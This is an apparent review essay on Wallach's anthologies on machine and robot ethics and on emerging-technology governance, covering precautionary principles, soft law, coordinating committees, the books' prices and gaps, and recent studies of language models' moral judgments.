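The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the demand for precaution partly to hazards such as asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time they had the proof it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is really a family of rules, and Per Sandin's paper provides a way to compare them. He found that they share a form: if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Each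 version fills in the four dimensions differently, as two well-known examples show:

| Dimension | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Wingspread statement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | No full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures |
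| Command | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone | Measures should be taken |

In a factory that mixes long carbon nanotubes into plastic to strengthen it, the *threat* is that workers who inhale the fibres could develop the cancers that asbestos causes, which would be serious and irreversible. Craig Poland and colleagues reported in 2008 that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. This result makes the threat credible, but there is still *uncertainty* about whether workers who breathe the dust will get cancer, and a rule that required evidence from humans would not yet apply.

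The *action* could be filters and masks, a limit on fibres in the air, or a ban. "Precautionary measures" covers all of these, while "cost-effective" probably favours the filters. The *command* makes the biggest difference. Under the Rio wording, a government may not use the missing evidence as a reason to do nothing, though it might have other reasons. Under the Wingspread wording, it should act, and the manufacturer has the burden of proof. A manufacturer and an environmental group arguing about "the precautionary principle" might agree about the threat and disagree only about the action.

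Even people who agree on all four dimensions may need a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the candidates conflict. The encyclopedia gives Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
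|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The *maximin* rule selects the option with the best worst case. Here that is doing nothing, whose worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. The *minimax regret* rule compares each result with the best one in the same column and selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Here that is adding iron, which can fall short by at most 5 points, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

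Maximin can also be far too cautious, because it can require giving up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where the threat is realistic, nobody can estimate the probabilities, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Filters in the nanotube factory could plausibly qualify, because they cost money but leave the product on the market. A ban would be harder to justify this way if the plastic were used in something people valued highly.

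All of this assumes that somebody has already spotted a threat. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, start earlier, with a research programme that joins social science to natural science and engineering "from the outset". The programme includes studying comparable technologies from the past, mapping current research, and following what the public and researchers think. For example, a social scientist in a nanotube laboratory could bring up the history of asbestos while the engineers were still choosing the length of the fibres. The engineers might then choose short ones, which would give regulators less reason for caution. Pirtle (2006), writing about nanotechnology, remarked that when conventional science policy has good results, it is almost by accident. Real-time assessment makes good results more likely, but the social scientist has no authority to make the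 engineers follow advice.

### Does law need a theory of technological change?

Lyria Bennett Moses argues in the paper that opens the part on regulation that the same kinds of legal problem recur with very different technologies, and that lawyers who study one technology at a time keep rediscovering them. Marchant takes four such problems from her 2007 work. The law may not restrict a new risk, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete.

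The nanotube factory could face several of these problems. Its lawyers may not know whether a nanotube counts as a new chemical or as ordinary carbon in a small size. If the law requires safety tests only above a certain weight, the factory could handle an enormous number of fibres without having to test them. Bennett Moses's list also helps correct the idea that law and technology are in a race. A faster legislature would help with missing and obsolete rules, but a court can often clarify an uncertain rule without a new statute.

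Gregory Mandel drew his lessons from biotechnology, which the United States regulated through several agencies under statutes written for other purposes. He found that this confused industry and the public and slowed both development and regulation. He wanted governments to gather data, fill gaps and bring agencies and outside groups together while a technology was still young. Little is known at that stage, but Mandel thought this was partly an advantage because companies and their critics have less to defend. Christopher Bosso's paper on nanomaterials is about how the old American regulatory system continues to control new materials, and most of Mandel's reforms would have to overcome that system.

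### The coordinating committee

The last part, "Coordination", includes Francis Fukuyama's paper on international rules for human biotechnology and Diana Bowman and Graeme Hodge's on transnational codes of conduct for nanotechnology. Such codes are soft law, which sets expectations that no government directly enforces. Soft law is quicker to write than a statute and can cross borders. But companies can ignore it, the public has fewer rights to take part, and any organisation can issue it, so there is soon a lot of it.

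The book ends with Marchant and Wallach's answer to this, "Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies", which first appeared in *Innovative Governance Models for Emerging Technologies* (2013). They made the argument at length for general readers in "Coordinating Technology Governance", a 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Marchant and Wallach begin with fragmentation. In the 2000s, American nanotechnology policy involved several federal agencies, a national initiative, a think-tank project, university centres, at least three standards bodies and a voluntary scheme by DuPont and an environmental group. Marchant and Wallach count more than a dozen significant soft law initiatives for nanotechnology. Many were worthwhile, but their organisers worked separately on the same issues, and nobody was responsible for identifying what they had all missed.

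The proposal is for one committee per technology, as an "issue manager". Marchant and Wallach compare it to the conductor of an orchestra. Its staff would:

- collect information about existing and proposed rules, and report gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies;
- give companies, officials, scientists and campaigners a place to negotiate;
- tell journalists and the public which harms are close and which are speculative;
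- help to adjust the pace of development, by encouraging research in some cases and by dealing with social problems before products reach the market in others.

For drones, the committee might point out that the Federal Aviation Administration would not address every surveillance concern, then work with industry and legislators on ways to manage and pay for the missing oversight. It would have to try soft law first and recommend legislation only if nothing else was possible or sufficient. It could still threaten legislation, warning an industry that the alternative to self-regulation was likely to be more bureaucratic.

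The committee's name varies, but the proposal is much the same throughout. Wallach and Marchant (2013) wrote of "Coordinating Committees" in a conference abstract. The name is "Governance Coordination Committee" in Marchant and Wallach's (2013) slides for the same conference and in the 2015 article, and by 2018 it was "governance coordinating committee". The abbreviation GCC fits the last two names.

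Marchant and Wallach acknowledge several difficulties. A committee without legal powers needs credibility to have influence, but its credibility depends partly on its influence. They suggest starting with a respected leader, perhaps someone retired from industry, government or the military. Funding is a harder problem. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on membership fees of $50,000 a year from companies, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join. Marchant and Wallach would consider public money, a foundation, or a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund together. They also ask whether critics will call the idea "hopelessly naive", and answer that governments manage complicated things once they recognise the need.

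The precedents Marchant and Wallach cite are less encouraging. The nanotechnology council was no longer active by 2015, and two other projects that had served as informal hubs, one for food biotechnology and one for nanotechnology, had each lasted about six years. The 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology also suggests that an influential committee could play the parties off against each other, which is in some tension with being an honest broker. An industry that the committee had warned about legislation might be less open with it afterwards. Still, Marchant and Wallach asked only for a pilot project, which would test at low cost whether a committee could overcome these problems.

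### From a pilot project to a global body for AI

The 2013 abstract proposed trying the model on robotics or synthetic biology, and two years later Marchant and Wallach added AI to robotics. These fields still had few rules, and opinions about them had not hardened as they had about genetically modified food. In 2016 the project Building Global Infrastructure to Ensure that AI and Robotics are Beneficial set out to try the model, starting with an international committee that national and regional committees would complement.

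Wallach and Marchant's 2018 paper mainly adds ways to give soft law some force. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice. A court can use an industry standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Insurers can refuse cover to companies without a risk management programme, and journals and research funders can require compliance. The committee would bring these institutions together and promote codes worth enforcing. This improves on the original proposal, in which influence rested mostly on reputation, but most of these penalties affect only companies that have signed a code or need something from the enforcer.

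Wallach and Marchant also proposed a Global Congress as a forerunner to the international body. It would begin with algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain, and set preliminary guidelines on when people may use them. They wanted it to meet somewhere relatively neutral because North American and European institutions dominated the existing discussions. Wallach later wrote *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* with Reuel and Kaspersen, which treats soft law as the tool available while governments are slow to agree on binding international rules for AI.

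No organisation seems to be doing the whole job of a governance coordinating committee for AI in 2026. The closest are probably the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments and others together, but neither has the committee's task of tracking every law, code and standard and pointing out what is missing.

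## Have the books served as references, and what do they leave out?

There is some evidence that scholars use *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* as a reference, and very little that they use *Emerging Technologies*. Scholarly journals don't seem to have reviewed either book. They often don't review reprint anthologies, since a reviewer would mostly be assessing papers that people had already debated for years.

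The best evidence is Vincent Müller's 2020 article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Müller cites the anthology once, where he complains that it is often unclear whether "machine ethics" means all of AI ethics or a part of it. He cites three other works at the same point, two of which (Moor's paper, and Floridi and Sanders's) Wallach and Asaro reprinted. His bibliography lists six of the anthology's 35 papers, all in their original places of publication, and the published version of the research priorities from the appendices. Müller therefore knew the anthology but mostly relied on the individual papers. He also wrote that the field had "no authoritative overviews", more than three years after the anthology came out.

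*Robot Morality and Artificial Moral Agency Bibliography* (Laas, 2020) leaves out the anthology, which Müller lists, though it includes three of the reprinted papers in their original form. It lists *Moral Machines*, which Müller leaves out, as well as three papers by Wallach and the blog he ran with Allen. Jason Borenstein, who contributed to the bibliography, co-wrote one of the papers in the anthology, so Laas's omission of the anthology is probably not due to ignorance of it.

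Citation counts would understate how much people use the anthology, because a scholar who discovers Moor's paper there will normally cite *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, where it first appeared. Jamie Harris used "Wallach" as a keyword in his 2022 history of research on AI rights, but counting those results would overstate the anthology's use because they also include references to *Moral Machines* and everything else Wallach wrote.

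There is little evidence that the governance volume, *Emerging Technologies*, has served as a reference. Its page in the law repository at Arizona State University, Marchant's own institution, had 909 views by April 2026. The researcher Pablo Stafforini lists the book in his online bibliography, and Wallach and Marchant cited their own introduction in 2018. None of this shows that anyone outside their circle learned the subject from the book.

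### What it costs to teach from them

A lecturer could hardly ask students to buy any of Wallach's eight-volume library, though the publisher describes it as a "one-stop resource for lecturers". In August 2026 the London bookseller Wildy was asking £520 for the hardback of Wallach and Asaro, or about £15 for each reprinted paper. Its price for the e-book in November was £330 with a single-user licence, so a class of twenty would have to spend £6,600. A German bookseller asked €416.99 for the e-book and listed its target group as "professional and scholarly", which seems right.

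Printed copies are also getting harder to find. In June 2026 one shop had sold out of Wallach and Asaro's volume, priced at £389.41, and another listed it as unavailable with no restock date. Wildy still offered to send a copy within a week, so libraries can still get the book.

*Emerging Technologies* is cheaper and easier to obtain. In late 2024 the hardback cost €369.95 in Germany and £290 at Wildy, where the publisher printed each copy to order in one to three weeks. Students have a much better option in Perlego, a subscription service that includes the book and charges less per month than a typical book costs, though they have to read it in Perlego's app.

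The strangest price is for the full set of Wallach's (2017) *Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies*. An Australian bookseller listed all eight volumes at A$2,625 and had them on sale for A$2,100. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, even the regular price is about £165 a volume, less than a third of what Wildy charges for the robot volume by itself, so the set was a reasonable deal for a library.

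The few syllabuses that bear on the question are consistent with this. In spring 2017 Don Howard taught a course on the anthology's subject at the University of Notre Dame. The syllabus, *Robot Ethics* (Howard 2017), required two books, Ronald Arkin's on lethal robots and a collection by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey. The anthology had been out for only a few weeks, so its absence is weak evidence about its quality. But Howard also planned to send his students a few extra readings electronically. Most lecturers would use a paper by Moor or Vallor this way, and they would not need the anthology except perhaps to help them choose.

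A course at John Cabot University in Rome assigned Wallach's "Ethics, Law, and Governance in the Development of Robots" in its seventh week, but the numbering of the readings shows that the course used Ronald Sandler's anthology rather than one of Wallach's.

### The alternatives

Four other collections compete with Wallach's, and he wrote or co-wrote a chapter in every one of them.

*Machine Ethics* (2011), which Michael and Susan Anderson edited for Cambridge University Press, is the closest book to *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics*. It mixes reprints with newer work and opens with the same paper by Moor that begins Wallach and Asaro's part on machine ethics. Allen, Wallach and Smit are in it too, as are Turkle, McDermott, Torrance and Sullins. In their introduction, Anderson and Anderson discuss a household robot that promises to tell its owner when her favourite programme is on. They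 doubt that the system could decide correctly if keeping the promise conflicted with a more important duty. The hardback lists at $216.30, but Cambridge brought out a paperback, Anderson and Anderson (2018), which costs £51. This book is the better purchase for anyone who mainly wants to know whether engineers can build moral machines, but it has much less on how robots affect the people who live with them.

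Lin, Abney and Bekey's *Robot Ethics* (2011) consists mostly of new essays and is easier for beginners. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its opening chapters introduce robotics and ethics to people who know neither, and Allen and Wallach's chapter summarizes *Moral Machines* well. Wallach and Asaro's anthology reprints Ryan Calo's paper on robots and privacy from this book. Lin, Abney and Ryan Jenkins edited a successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0*, which uses self-driving cars as its main case.

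Sandler's *Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (2014) covers roughly the ground of Wallach's whole library in 37 chapters, and Springer's page for the book quotes a reviewer who stresses its use to students. Its part on robotics and AI has only four chapters, including Wallach's and an extract from Ray Kurzweil on the singularity, which is not much for a specialist but about right for two weeks of a general course. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) consists of new essays, including one by Wallach and Vallor on value alignment and virtue. It is the only one of the four published after the anthologies, and the best place to see philosophers respond to machine learning.

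Unlike the others, Wallach and Asaro collect the original papers from both fields in one place. A historian of machine ethics or a doctoral student would want that, though the student probably has access to the journals anyway.

### What the selections leave out

Eighteen of the 35 papers in *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* date from 2007 or earlier, including seven from 2006, and the newest are from 2014. The selection is therefore a good record of the years when the field formed, but it is unlikely to cover deep learning, which became the main method in AI during the early 2010s.

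Müller divides the ethics of AI and robotics into ten themes, which provide a rough check on the anthology's coverage. The anthology is strong on relations between humans and robots, machine ethics, and artificial moral agents. It also has Calo on privacy, Bostrom on superintelligence and Lin on autonomous cars. No title concerns manipulation, opacity (nobody can tell how a system reached its output), bias or employment. A paper can discuss something that its title doesn't mention, but the titles are enough to show that the editors were thinking more about robots than about software that decides who gets a loan. Müller thinks that robots worry the public more, but that AI systems are likely to have the greater impact.

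No title concerns autonomous weapons either, and this omission is harder to explain by date. Laas's bibliography has 24 journal articles, and seven of them are about military robots, all from 2013 or earlier. Both editors wrote one, so they obviously knew the debate. Asaro published "Modelling the moral user", on the design and regulation of lethal robots, in 2009, and Wallach and Allen proposed a first step towards limiting such weapons in 2013. The editors had a good reason to leave the subject out, since Allenby's volume in the same series was about military technology. The paper by Michael Nagenborg and colleagues on European regulation does use some military examples. The omission matters little to a library that owns the whole set, but someone who buys only the robot volume gets no paper devoted to autonomous weapons, though it has four on robots as carers.

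The gap on bias is easier to excuse. Most of the work Müller cites on bias appeared in 2016 or later. So did the article Laas lists by Ayanna Howard and Borenstein, who discuss how bias could affect a robot peacekeeper, a self-driving car and a medical robot. Still, Helen Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman had written about bias in computer systems in 1996. Wallach and Asaro instead chose a short, general paper by Nissenbaum on values in design, but the 1996 paper would have aged better.

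Six of the 28 titles in *Emerging Technologies* mention nanotechnology or a branch of it, such as nanomedicine, and none mentions AI. Bill Joy's article and the reply to it cover robotics, but they are about distant dangers. This balance made sense for people who had worked on nanotechnology through the 2000s, when governments were paying for research on its social effects and many expected it to be the next big problem for regulators. By late 2016 the balance already looked dated, and Marchant and Wallach had themselves been proposing AI and robotics as the test case for their coordinating committee.

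The book can be defended as a work on governance in general, and some of its lessons do carry over to AI. Müller warns that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how far existing rules, such as product liability, already reach, and Bennett Moses's questions about when old law fits a new technology are what they need. Soft law has also multiplied for AI much as it did for nanotechnology. The papers on oversight of nanomaterials are less useful, so a regulator who had read only this book would be well prepared to ask who is in charge but poorly prepared to ask what to measure. A fibre that a toxicologist tests for harm to the lungs will be the same next year, whereas an AI company can change its product overnight. Some of the harms Müller discusses, such as manipulation, also depend on what information the system has about a particular person.

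### Which questions are still open?

Some of the older papers have become more interesting because researchers can now run the tests they proposed. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried a version of Allen, Varner and Zinser's moral Turing test on the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by the model without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better on almost every measure. They then guessed the source of each evaluation, with better than chance accuracy. GPT-4 therefore met the comparative standard, which is to be judged no less moral than people, but failed the original one, which is to be indistinguishable from them, possibly because its answers were too good. But the participants judged written evaluations, whereas the comparative version of the test uses descriptions of actions, which are a better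 guide to whether a machine is moral.

Language models can also give inconsistent moral advice. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. A follow-up with 474 people found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question. If a nurse asked whether to try again with a patient who had refused treatment, such a model might answer "no", and it might also answer "no" if she asked whether to accept the refusal.

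The Andersons' program cannot make this mistake because its input is scores rather than the question itself, but working from scores is all it can do. Language models accept any dilemma in plain English, which removes much of the preparation the Andersons had to do by hand, but nobody wrote down the rule the models follow. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. This is a new form of the old worry about bottom-up approaches, since the designers were training for something else and produced a moral habit they had not chosen. The best models are now well ahead of those in the study and may not share this habit.

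In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself by giving models 1,000 scenarios and marking the answers against more than 23,000 criteria from experts, including whether a model had identified the considerations that mattered. Wallach and Asaro put recognising an ethically significant situation first among the abilities of a moral machine, but hardly any of the papers they collected could test it. A model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it did on the scenarios. This is some evidence against the hope that ethics will simply come with general intelligence, a possibility Bostrom raised in his 2003 paper.

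Other parts of the anthology look weaker than they did. Müller doubts that a self-driving car will ever have to solve a trolley problem, and he thinks such cases offer nothing new to ethics or to programmers. The common moral problems of driving are speeding, risky overtaking and following too closely, and traffic law already covers most of them. If he is right, Lin's example of a choice between two motorcyclists is a poor guide to what designers should worry about. Müller also mentions that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield found it is very easy to modify a robot that follows ethical rules so that it follows unethical ones, which is a problem for the whole project of machine ethics.

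The dispute about responsibility has moved into law. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving concluded that accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. This fits Johnson and Miller's view, since all of these are people or institutions. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament considered giving robots their own legal status for civil liability, which was close to the question Solum asked in 1992. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that this would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome".
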